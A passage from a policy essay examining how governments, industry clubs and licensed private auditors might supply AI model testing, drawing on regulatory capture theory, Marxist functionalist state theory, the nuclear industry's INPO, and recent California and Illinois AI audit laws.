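Officials who have spent years building an industry want it to succeed, and they may come to see strict oversight as a threat to their own work. Vogel accepts that marketcraft can go wrong in this way. He writes that banks had captured their American regulators before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the regulators were wary of rules that might annoy important firms.

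The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known example of the conflict. In 1954 Congress made it responsible both for encouraging private companies to develop nuclear power and for licensing their reactors and protecting the public. Two years later, its advisory committee on reactor safety reviewed a company's plan for an experimental reactor in Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo, and concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway, arguing that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could get an operating licence. But by then the company would have spent heavily on the reactor, and a refusal would have seriously set back the industry that the commission was supposed to encourage.

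In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development. The split ended the formal conflict between the two jobs, but the industry could still lobby its new regulator.

The Bureau of Standards also promoted industry, but it had no licensing power, so a manufacturer whose instrument failed a test could still sell it. This suggests that the danger is greatest when the same officials both promote an industry and decide whether its products may be used.

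CAISI falls between these two cases. It is part of NIST, as the Bureau is now called. It cannot block a model, but its findings can embarrass a developer, so its officials could face pressure to soften them. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, has economic growth as its main mission, and that could conflict with safety. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State for that reason.

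Moving CAISI to the Department of Energy might only replace one conflict of interest with another. The department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work on developing nuclear power. The move also would not protect CAISI from the White House, which, according to Transformer, removed the centre's head in April 2026, four days after he started.

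In Britain, officials might also be tempted to protect the auditors. AISI is part of the department that wants the country to lead the world in assurance services. Ministers who have promised growth could welcome a rising number of certificates without asking how much assurance each one provides. Under Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal, UKAS would certify the firms, so the department would be less directly involved in that decision. But AISI would still help write the requirements, and the proposal is attractive partly because it would help British firms win contracts.

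## The functionalist account: states secure what capitalism needs but firms cannot supply

Functionalists would expect a government to test AI models and promote the AI industry at the same time, as Britain's does. On their account, states supply things like standards and testing because business as a whole depends on them, and a state funded by taxes has a stake in whether business thrives. The argument goes back to Karl Marx, and West German Marxists developed it in the 1970s to explain railways, schools and labour law. It is a functional explanation, meaning one that explains an institution by its useful effect on a larger system.

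Competing companies depend on conditions that none of them can supply at a profit, such as roads, courts and common measures. Competition also pushes each company to damage conditions that they all share. A chemical firm that cleans its waste has higher costs than a rival that dumps it in the river, so it loses business. Functionalists think only the state can supply and protect these conditions, because it is outside the competition and doesn't need to make a profit. This serves business owners as a group, though it sometimes requires the state to act against particular owners, such as the one who dumps waste.

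This is close to Olson's argument about why groups fail to act in their common interest. In *Inventing the State*, the libertarian economist Anthony de Jasay describes the West German version as social contract theory grafted on to Marxism, and companies do take the place of the citizens who need a state to make them cooperate. Functionalists differ from Samuelson, who counted everyone's benefits and asked how much a society should spend. They ask why governments spend what they do, and they expect the benefit to business to explain most of it.

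### From roads to testing laboratories

In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he filled in 1857 and 1858, Marx asked why governments built roads. A country may need a road that would never earn enough in tolls to repay a private builder. In that case, he wrote, "capital shifts the burden on to the shoulders of the state", which pays out of taxes. A capitalist would build a road only if he had enough money to wait years for a return and there was enough traffic to provide one. The first railway between Liverpool and Manchester met these conditions, because Liverpool's cotton brokers and Manchester's manufacturers both needed it.

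Marx thought capitalism was most developed where private investors paid for roads and canals themselves. A testing body funded by rich AI developers would therefore fit this view at least as well as a government institute does.

His collaborator Friedrich Engels predicted the opposite shift in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), with the state eventually having to take over railways, telegraphs and other enterprises that had outgrown private ownership. He called the modern state "the ideal personification of the total national capital", meaning that it represents a country's capitalists as a whole and protects the general conditions of capitalist production against both workers and individual capitalists. He did not regard state ownership as socialism, because workers would still work for wages.

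In the 1970s, a group of West German Marxists returned to Engels's phrase and wanted to derive the form of the state from the nature of capitalism, so their argument became known as the derivation debate. They rejected the view, then common among communist parties, that the largest companies had turned the state into their tool. Holloway and Picciotto's *State and Capital* later collected several of their essays in English.

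Altvater (1972), in *Notes on Some Problems of State Interventionism*, called the state a "fictitious total capitalist" because it serves the interests that capitalists share but cannot end their conflicts with one another. He gave it four functions, and the AI counterparts in the table are present-day applications of them.

| The state's function | Altvater's examples | A possible counterpart in AI |
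|---|---|---|
| Create the general material conditions of production | Roads, canals, postal services, schools, water supply | Free test software such as Inspect |
| Set and protect the general legal system | Contract law, weights and measures offices, testing laboratories, patent offices | Common test methods and standards |
| Regulate conflict between workers and owners, by force if necessary | Wage regulation, suppression of class struggles | Rules on using AI to monitor employees |
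| Secure and expand national business on the world market | Currency, foreign relations, military support | Help for national developers and auditors selling abroad |

Altvater gave several reasons why private investors avoid some of this work. It may cost too much for one company or take too long to pay back. The market may be too small, or the profit lower than investors can earn elsewhere. Some results are hard to sell, such as research findings or a street that has to be open to everyone. Published test results are also hard to sell, because anyone can read them.

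Private firms can still profit from part of the work. Altvater pointed out that a construction company makes money by building a bridge for the government, even if no investor could make money by owning the bridge. A software firm could likewise earn a fee for writing test software that the government then gives away.

Altvater thought that companies accept limits on themselves only after catastrophes, conflicts and struggles, because competition stops them from doing so earlier. In his view, states do not calmly work out what business needs and supply it. A factory owner who shortened the working day alone would fall behind his rivals, and it took legislation to impose a limit on all of them. He concluded that workers' struggles can help preserve capitalism by forcing through measures that employers need as a group but resist individually. He also thought that public supply can't grow so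 large that it exhausts private investment, since the state pays for it with money that companies could otherwise have invested.

### Taxes, votes and public trust

Capitalist states that hold elections also need the public's support. The American economist James O'Connor argued in *The Fiscal Crisis of the State* (1973) that these states have two jobs that often conflict. They must help investors make and reinvest profits, which Marxists call accumulation, and they must keep the public's loyalty, which O'Connor called legitimation. He was writing about legitimacy in the descriptive sense.

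O'Connor sorted public spending in the same way. "Social capital", such as roads and training, makes private business more profitable, while "social expenses", such as welfare payments, prevent unrest. Most programmes do some of both. The state takes on a growing share of the costs of production while the profits stay in private hands, so its spending tends to grow faster than its revenue.

A published test of an AI model is social capital if it saves a bank the cost of testing the model, and a social expense if it mainly reassures people who would otherwise want the model withdrawn. An institute of AISI's size can't strain a national budget by itself, but it competes for money with hospitals and pensions, which do far more to keep voters content.

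*Theses on the Theory of the State* (Offe and Ronge, 1975) explains why officials care about profits without assuming that business controls the officials. In a capitalist country, private owners decide what to produce, and the state is funded by taxes that depend on how much those owners invest. Officials of any party therefore want healthy investment, because without it they would have no money for their policies. But because parties win office through elections, voters alone appear to determine how the state uses its resources. In another 1975 essay, Offe argued that a capitalist state can survive only if it denies being capitalist.

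An AI testing institute that obviously served the industry would reassure nobody, so it may sometimes have to embarrass a developer to be believed. Functionalists should therefore expect such an institute to have some real independence, at least until its findings threaten investment on a large scale.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), thought states in this position were fragile. When a government openly manages the economy, people stop treating bad outcomes as nobody's fault and expect the government to justify them. If it can't offer reasons or benefits they accept, it loses their support, which it can't restore by administrative order. Offe and Ronge similarly argued that once jobs and profits visibly depend on policy, people are less willing to see success or failure in the market as earned.

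Government testing of AI carries this risk too. If a government tested a model and someone then used it to shut down a hospital's network, many people would blame the government as well as the developer. The loss of trust could then spread from the company to the state, even though ministers set up the testing institute to maintain trust.

### What the account predicts for AI

If functionalists are right, governments will supply tests and standards that reassure users and investors without stopping development, even when some developers object, because one careless developer can frighten customers away from all of them. Governments will mostly leave profitable work to private firms. Altvater cited West German municipal laws that let a town go into business only if private enterprise couldn't do the work as well or as cheaply. Public supply of tests and standards should also grow in bursts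 after frightening incidents, rather than steadily as models improve.

The worked example of the five developers shows how the predicted amount differs from the efficient one. With total spending of £G million, the developers together gained 10√G and the public gained another 10√G. A club of developers chose to spend £25m, while the efficient level was £100m. Now suppose that 4√G of the public's gain goes to businesses that use AI, such as banks and insurers. Business as a whole then gains 14√G, and its marginal benefit, 7/√G, equals the marginal cost of 1 when G = 49, so the predicted amount is £49m.

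A state that served only business as a whole would therefore ensure that £49m was spent on testing. If the developers had to pay all of it, they would have reason to object, because they would be £4m worse off than under their own club. But £49m is less than half of what would be best for everyone. Functionalists would explain any spending above £49m by the need to keep the public's loyalty.

Much of what governments have done so far fits these predictions. AISI and CAISI can test models but can't block them. The White House's new task force is reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, the sort of work Altvater expected to follow a shock. According to *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025), the EU's AI Act obliges developers to pay for evaluations and faced strong corporate resistance. The paper also criticises the Act for exempting police, migration control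 and national security from transparency requirements. Functionalists could point out that most of the people affected by these exemptions, such as migrants, have little influence over investment or elections.

The rival accounts also fit most of this evidence. On the market-failure account, a government would also require evaluations that companies don't want to pay for, and any elected government might act after a scare. Evidence would support functionalism in particular if it showed that governments supply what business needs even where this differs from what everyone else needs. One could compare two harms that are equally serious for their victims, only one of which threatens investment or public order. Functionalists would expect public testing to concentrate on the harm that poses this threat.

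### What would count against it

A public institute that stayed short of money for many years would be evidence against functionalism, particularly if investors and users clearly needed it. CAISI, which lost a director after four days in the job and has stopped publishing its research, may become such a case if its troubles last. If investment in AI kept growing anyway, that would suggest either that the industry didn't need a trusted public tester or that the state doesn't reliably supply what the industry needs.

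If the leading developers asked for binding safety rules and a government refused, that would also be awkward for functionalists. Functionalists could reply that the leading developers are not business as a whole. Large companies sometimes want rules that burden their smaller rivals, as Fligstein's work on markets would suggest, so a refusal might serve business in general. This reply is fair if other companies clearly stood to lose from the rules. Without evidence of that, it makes the theory very hard to refute, because functionalists could count both acceptance and refusal as support.

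The reply to the underfunded institute has a similar weakness, because a functionalist can always say that the state will supply what business needs in the long run. Testing the claim requires setting a time limit and identifying the need before seeing what the government does. For example, a functionalist might predict that if insurers refuse to cover AI systems because nobody can assess them, the government will fund shared assessment methods within five years. The prediction would fail if neither the government nor private bodies funded them in that time.

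Public testing by itself is little proof of the functionalist account. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, in *Historical materialism*, insisted that a theory of the capitalist state must tie the state's functions to the specific features of capitalism, or it can't distinguish that state from others. The Soviet Union had official standards and state laboratories but had no private investors to reassure. Any complex economy may need common standards, so functionalists have to explain something more specific, such as why a government tests for some harms and neglects others.

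### Does the benefit explain the institution?

Even if a testing institute steadies investment, that may not be why it exists. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made this objection in "Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory" (1982). He thought Marxists often showed that an institution benefited capitalists and then assumed that this explained why it existed.

Elster set strict conditions for a functional explanation. Suppose a testing institute keeps investors calm. This effect must benefit some group, here business owners. The institute's creators must not have intended the effect, and the owners must not recognise that the institute causes it. Finally, the effect must feed back through the owners to keep the institute going. Natural selection provides such a feedback loop in biology, but Elster saw no general equivalent in politics.

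His condition about intention rules out some of the AI cases. The British government has said it wants to promote the assurance industry. If ministers fund assurance because they want that industry to grow, their intention explains the policy without a theory about the needs of capitalism.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose book *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) was one of Elster's targets, replied that a functional explanation can be well supported before anyone knows the mechanism. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and naturalists had good reason to believe this before Darwin explained how it came about. Cohen argued that the support comes from a general pattern in which a feature tends to appear wherever it would bring a certain benefit. Elster answered that something else might cause the pattern, and that only knowing the mechanism could rule this out.

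For AI, Cohen's defence would need evidence that testing institutes appear where they would steady investment and not elsewhere. There are few institutes to compare, and they have influenced one another. The British, American and Japanese institutes appeared within two years of one another, which imitation could explain just as well as a shared need. Until there are more cases, Elster's demand for a mechanism is reasonable.

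### Officials who need investors

In "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977), the American sociologist Fred Block explained why officials avoid policies that might unsettle investors, even when nobody has lobbied them. Officials want to stay in office and protect their budgets. When investors lose confidence, they invest less, unemployment rises, tax revenue falls and the governing party loses votes. No investor needs to understand what capitalism requires, because each one only has to decide where to put his money. Offe and Ronge had described much the same dependence on private investment two years earlier, and Block spelled out how it affects officials' decisions.

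Business confidence explains what governments avoid better than it explains what they supply. A minister may drop a strict testing rule because she fears a developer will build its next data centre abroad. That fear gives her no reason to fund a good testing institute, unless investors are worried about unsafe models.

Block's answer was that reforms come from public pressure. Officials often welcome this pressure because it lets them expand the state's role, but they shape the reforms so that business can tolerate them. They have the most freedom during wars and depressions, when they depend less on business confidence. Applied to AI, this suggests that public institutes will gain money and powers during a period of alarm and lose some of them when the alarm fades. In most countries, enough information about budgets and legal powers is public for researchers to check this.

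Theda Skocpol, another American sociologist, thought Marxists still underestimated the state itself, because officials have aims of their own and some governments are much better than others at achieving them. In the early 1980s, she and Kenneth Finegold compared two parts of the New Deal, the US government's response to the Depression. The programme for industry did badly, partly because the government had few experienced officials and had to rely on businesspeople to write and run the codes for their own industries. The farm programme did better because the Department of Agriculture already had trained economists and administrators. Industry and farming were both in desperate need, so need alone can't explain the difference.

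A government with an equally strong need for AI testing might likewise have a much weaker institute than AISI if it couldn't recruit people who know how to test. Governments also have their own reasons to study AI, as CAISI's classified work suggests. Security agencies would want to know what a model can do whether or not this helps the companies that sell it. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel argue that states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other, and reject the idea that they are purely adversaries.

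States spied and fought long before capitalism, and the Soviet Union did both without it. A functionalist could still count security as part of Altvater's fourth function, since security protects national business abroad. But if every state activity counts as a service to business, the theory no longer explains why governments do one thing rather than another.

The British political theorist Bob Jessop was a more sympathetic critic. His *Recent theories of the capitalist state* (Jessop, 1977) credited the West German theorists with an advance because they had explained why a state must sometimes act against particular capitalists. But he thought they had shown only that capitalism is possible if a state behaves like Engels's ideal capitalist, not that any actual state will do so or how its officials would come to act this way.

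Jessop argued against Offe that no internal organisation can guarantee that a state will serve capital. He wrote that state power "can be more or less capitalist depending on the situation", and he wanted theories to account for other classes and for forces unrelated to class. A weaker version of functionalism is compatible with this criticism. Public bodies that help investment may keep their funding more easily than bodies that threaten it, though much also depends on political conflict and the skill of officials. This version is consistent with a state neglecting its testing institute, but it doesn't predict whether a particular country will get a good one.

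### Present-day critics of AI policy

Several critics now explain AI policy by the power of business, though few make the West German argument. Ericson and colleagues blame a neoliberal outlook that trusts markets and treats people as rational, self-sufficient individuals. They find it in European data protection law, which relies on individual consent even though hardly anyone can understand what AI systems do with their data. They also find it in the AI Act, which mainly assesses harm to individual users and has no framework for harm to whole communities. Ericson and colleagues describe the fines that regulators rely on as a minor operating cost for large companies.

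This paper uses "capital" to mean specific large corporations and relies heavily on lobbying as an explanation. Ericson and colleagues say that these corporations' interests conflict with the public's, even from the viewpoint of someone who wants capitalism to last. Altvater would have agreed that individual companies can endanger capitalism, but he expected the state to restrain them for that reason. The paper describes a state that largely fails to do so.

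AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* also examines corporate influence. It classifies how large AI companies shape public debate and regulation, and draws lessons from tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil. If such influence explains policy, governments can usually be expected to do what the most powerful companies want. Functionalists instead expect governments to overrule those companies when business as a whole would benefit.

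The European Union provides evidence for both views. It passed the AI Act despite corporate resistance, which is hard to explain if the companies were in control. But by October 2025, according to AI Accountability Lab, the president of the European Commission had moved from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation. Lobbying could explain the change, and so could Block's mechanism if officials feared that Europe was losing investment, but the public statements aren't enough to tell which.

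Other critics focus on government support for the industry. Data & Society's *The Big AI State* (2026) finds that the US government is intervening in markets on an extraordinary scale to support the AI sector, according to a summary in DAIR's *Research & Policy Primers*. The AI Now Institute describes a rise in public-private arrangements that no longer fit a simple division between state and market. Shearer and Davies (2025) argue that the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan recognises that the state can shape technology but is "either blind or resigned" to the market power of a handful of companies.

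Functionalism says that states supply what business as a whole needs and private investors won't provide, so support for one industry is limited evidence for it. States might help a sector that already attracts enormous private investment because of lobbying or rivalry with other countries, and that help might harm businesses that compete with AI companies for electricity. Public test methods are closer to what Altvater described, because many companies can use them and none can easily charge for them.

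Ericson and colleagues also make recommendations to governments, which are separate from their explanation of what governments have done. They want regulators to be openly sceptical of capital and to use penalties other than fines, such as suspending a system or excluding its maker from public contracts. They call for limits on lobbying and on movement between government and industry jobs, and for publicly funded AI laboratories that work outside commercial pressures.

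Someone could accept the functionalist explanation and still reject this programme. A supporter of capitalism might agree that public testing exists to keep investment flowing and see that as an excellent reason to fund it. Someone who thinks the explanation is wrong might still want suspensions and tighter lobbying rules because fines don't deter large companies.

Combining the explanation with the programme is harder. If governments reliably serve capital, there is little point in asking them to confront it. Jessop found this problem in the communist theories of his time, which described the state as fused with the largest companies and then proposed that popular movements take it over and use it. The paper can avoid the contradiction by claiming only that business strongly influences governments, which leaves room for other people to influence them too.

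Offe and Ronge's own theory also allows for this. They observed that many of the major conflicts of the 1960s took place in schools, universities, hospitals and other organisations that support the market without selling anything. Because these organisations don't depend on sales, people can fight politically over what they do. A public testing institute is one such organisation, so unions, patients and legislators can press it to test for the harms that worry them and to publish what it finds, even if a government sets it up mainly to reassure investors.

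## The case for supply by private bodies and industry clubs

If unions and patients can press a public institute to change its tests, developers and ministers can too. Defenders of private supply would therefore keep the work outside government where possible. They add that most people who understand advanced models work for the companies that build them, and that agencies are slow. The Project on Government Oversight (1999), a watchdog group, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that American power companies claimed to have made. Some remedies the NRC chose in 1978 were still missing from plants two decades later. The group wanted a tougher regulator, but an agency that slow would struggle to keep up with AI models that change every few months.

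In 1971, two American economists traced the trouble to officials' incentives. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", George Stigler claimed that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a state can give them subsidies and keep out new competitors. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, William Niskanen described officials who want bigger budgets and know what their work costs when the legislature doesn't. They can keep asking for more until the total cost almost equals the total benefit. In the worked example of the five developers, the efficient level of testing was £100m, but a bureau like this could spend up to £400m, at which point the cost would equal the benefit.

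Niskanen's theory that bureaus obtain oversized budgets doesn't describe CAISI very well. The centre has about $15m this year, according to Transformer, roughly a sixth of what Britain's AISI receives. Stigler's theory that industries capture their regulators is more worrying, but it also applies to private supply. Developers that can influence a public agency may also be able to influence a private auditor, or the law on who may audit.

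Companies have sometimes introduced safety measures before any law required them. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let its competitors use the design, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) thinks AI developers could do the same if governments rewarded them with tax credits, public contracts and prizes. Volvo gained a reputation for safety that lasted after its competitors adopted the belt, but an AI developer that gives away a better safety test can't count on customers noticing.

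### Clubs and lighthouses

In "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), the economist James Buchanan asked how many people should share a club good, such as a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop growing when the saving from one more member no longer makes up for the added crowding.

Suppose some developers share a secure testing laboratory that costs £36m a year. Each additional member lengthens the queue, costing every member another £1m a year in delays. With four members, each pays £9m and loses £3m to delays, for a total of £12m. The total is lowest with six members, at £11m, and is back to £12m with nine, so the six have no reason to admit a seventh.

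Crowding matters less for information. A warning about a new kind of attack is just as useful after ten companies have read it. But each new reader might leak it, so a club that shares warnings may still prefer to stay small. Buchanan's theory also doesn't account for benefits to outsiders, which the club of five developers ignored when it stopped at £25m.

Ronald Coase questioned how many goods fall outside private supply. Economists from John Stuart Mill to Samuelson had used the lighthouse as an example of a good that governments must provide, since no ship can be made to pay for a light it has already seen. In "The Lighthouse in Economics" (1974), Coase reported that private owners had built and run many of England's lighthouses. In 1820 they still ran 22 out of 46, and their income came from tolls that agents collected from ships in port.

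David Van Zandt (1993) and Elodie Bertrand (2006) pointed out that a private lighthouse owner relied on rights from the Crown or Parliament, which set the toll and made it compulsory. Coase had described these arrangements, but he treated the government's role as little more than protecting property. Van Zandt thought this used the word "private" too loosely. Parliament later had the remaining private lighthouses bought out after shipowners complained about the tolls.

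The lighthouses are good evidence that private owners can produce a public good, but much weaker evidence that they can do it without a state to make people pay. Samuelson also objected that even a toll that can be collected is wasteful if it keeps ships away, because the lighthouse could have served them at no extra cost.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is closer to Buchanan's club. American power companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant has belonged to it from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

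The companies and INPO together write performance criteria that are often stricter than the law. Teams then visit each plant to see how well it meets them. Many of the visitors work at other companies' plants, so they know what to look for and take ideas back to their own plants. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. After a visit, the team briefs the company's chief executive, and the plant receives a written report and a numerical rating. Members' dues paid for most of INPO's $81.6m budget in 2007.

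If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. The last resort is to suspend the company, which INPO had never needed to do by 2007. Suspension would make it harder for the company to get insurance. Many plants share a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can check INPO's reports for anything that makes a plant a bad risk. Members must keep the reports confidential, so the public can't read them, but INPO encourages plants to show the NRC their results.

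In the early 1980s, the typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures. INPO was only one cause of the improvement. The NRC also tightened its requirements after the accident, and owners earned more from a plant that ran without interruption.

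### The regulator behind the club

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years in the 1980s while the owner did little about it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Pressure from other companies worked much better once a public regulator had closed the plant.

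Private and government oversight together did not guarantee safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. By then INPO had been evaluating American plants for two decades, and the NRC had been inspecting them for longer. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture and had its teams check every other American plant for similar weaknesses.

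Devanney, who thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the NRC's, gives more credit to the Price-Anderson Act. Under this law, a serious accident at one plant can leave the owners of all the others liable for part of the cost. He describes the companies as one another's insurers. No law or executive order created INPO, as he stresses, but Congress created the shared liability that gave the companies such a strong reason to inspect each other.

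INPO has never operated without the NRC, so nobody knows whether it could. The Peach Bottom case suggests it would have trouble with the companies that most need inspecting. Nuclear companies did not expect INPO to replace the NRC.

### Are AI developers hostages of each other?

Rees's title refers to companies that suffer for one another's mistakes. AI developers are in this position to some extent. A disaster involving one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them, and frightened customers may not distinguish between developers.

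AI developers' fortunes are less closely tied than those of nuclear power companies, though. No equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes Google pay for an accident at Anthropic. In 1979 most American power companies sold electricity in separate territories, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and can gain from a rival's embarrassment. Officials can also single out one company. In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Transformer reports, and the direct harm fell on Anthropic.

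Nuclear safety also made money for plant operators, which some AI safety work may not do for developers. A plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity, whereas a developer that discovers its model can help someone make a weapon faces a delay and more expense.

A government could require AI developers to share the cost of a very large accident, which would give each a financial reason to care how carefully the others test. In return, developers would probably ask for a limit on their total liability, like the one the nuclear industry received under the Price-Anderson Act, and the public would bear any losses above that limit.

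The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is AI's closest equivalent to INPO. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* suggests that a body like this could keep safety standards up to date with daily practice, though he would prefer a federal law with fines for companies that break the standards. The founders did not give the Forum INPO's job of inspecting and rating its members.

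An information-sharing centre could include many more companies. Members typically report attacks to the centre's staff, who warn the others without naming the victim. American banks set up such a centre in 1999, a year after the government encouraged industries to do so. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. They ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations.

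Even this kind of club needs help from the state. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified intelligence with developers, because no company can deal with foreign spies alone. Competitors that exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. The US Cybersecurity Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without that worry. A draft federal bill would extend that act to 2035, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

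Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to an outside organisation. In September 2026, he committed Anthropic to hosting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see more than someone who receives a finished model for a fortnight, including how a company uses models it hasn't released.

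A developer could withdraw its invitation to evaluators, whereas a power company can't remove the inspectors the NRC has stationed at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. The value of the pledges also depends on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish what they find. Voluntary promises warrant some caution. According to Arbel, OpenAI publicly committed a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and then gave the team only 1 to 2%.

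### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the regulatory market that Brundage and colleagues discussed. It is meant to combine private expertise with public authority. The government might set a maximum rate at which a model's safeguards may fail under attack, and license private regulators to keep developers within that limit. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and less intrusive methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients repeatedly exceeded the limit.

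Using private regulators would bring in private money and technical staff, and officials wouldn't need to write detailed rules for technology that soon changes. Officials would still need to know whether the regulators were doing their job. Otherwise developers could choose the most lenient one, and competition would make oversight worse.

Measuring outcomes could prevent this for common harms. If one regulator's clients leaked far more customer files than other regulators' clients, officials would notice. It would work much less well for rare disasters. A regulator could overlook for years the risk that a model would help someone start an epidemic, and its record would look perfect until the epidemic happened. For harms like that, the government would have to judge the regulator's tests, which takes the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

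### What the laws require

California and Illinois have each enacted parts of this idea. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates officially recognised auditors called independent verification organisations. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to choose them and when to remove them. An auditor can take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

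The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, so no developer has to hire an auditor. As an incentive, early drafts in 2025 would have protected developers with certified models from some lawsuits. Under the final Act, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Legislators also dropped a plan for a state AI standards and safety commission, which was still in the January version described by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

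AB 1405, signed on the same day, regulates auditors more strictly. From 2029 only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and people will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it, but the final version bars this only while they are working on the audit.

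Running a register is expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5m to $10m a year for an earlier version of the scheme. The upper figure equals what Congress appropriated for CAISI this year.

Illinois did almost the reverse of California. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, but the state doesn't license the auditors. The rule covers developers with annual revenue above $500m that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, originally SB 315, requires the auditor to be competent and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but can remove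 trade secrets and security details.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has obeyed the Act, which includes following its own published safety plan. A developer with a weak plan could pass by following it. Fines are capped at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the Act covers.

| Scheme | Who may audit | Must developers hire an auditor? | What the audit examines |
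|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Auditors can seek official recognition; others may still work | No | The risks of an AI system, with methods the auditor proposes |
| California AB 1405 | Only registered auditors, from 2029 | No | The Act mainly sets rules for auditors' conduct |
| Illinois SB 315 | Any competent, independent auditor | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | Whether the developer obeyed the Act and its own safety plan |
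| Draft Great American AI Act | Only auditors licensed by CAISI | Yes, large developers | Obedience to the law, and whether the safety plan reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |

The draft Great American AI Act comes closest to a full regulatory market. CAISI would license the auditors, and the draft would authorise $100m a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. Auditors would have to judge whether a developer's safety plan is good enough and whether the developer follows it. They would send their reports to CAISI and could refer violations to the attorney general. But developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer. Auditors would also have one less reason to be careful, because people who suffered a loss from a model could not sue its auditor, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

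The bill's sponsors had not introduced it in Congress by mid-2026. For three years, the draft would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, probably including the Illinois audit requirement. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft for this reason, and that one ran advertisements against a sponsor. He thought the draft's safety gains were real and deserved more attention, but doubted it would ever have passed.

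The Illinois bill met much less opposition, passing the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. Stigler would have asked what they stood to gain. A mild law might help large developers avoid a stricter one, or give them a public record of good behaviour at a modest cost. It is unlikely to protect them from smaller rivals, because companies below the revenue threshold are exempt from the audit.

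At first, the companies will have few auditors to choose from. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that the Act relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet. The developers that need audits in 2028 will be the profession's first big customers, and they will choose and pay their own auditors.

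## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the developer be trusted?

An auditor that wants the developer to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. If auditors report honestly anyway, a government can license them and let developers hire whichever they like. Otherwise, the government has to choose the auditors, pay them, or test the models with its own staff.

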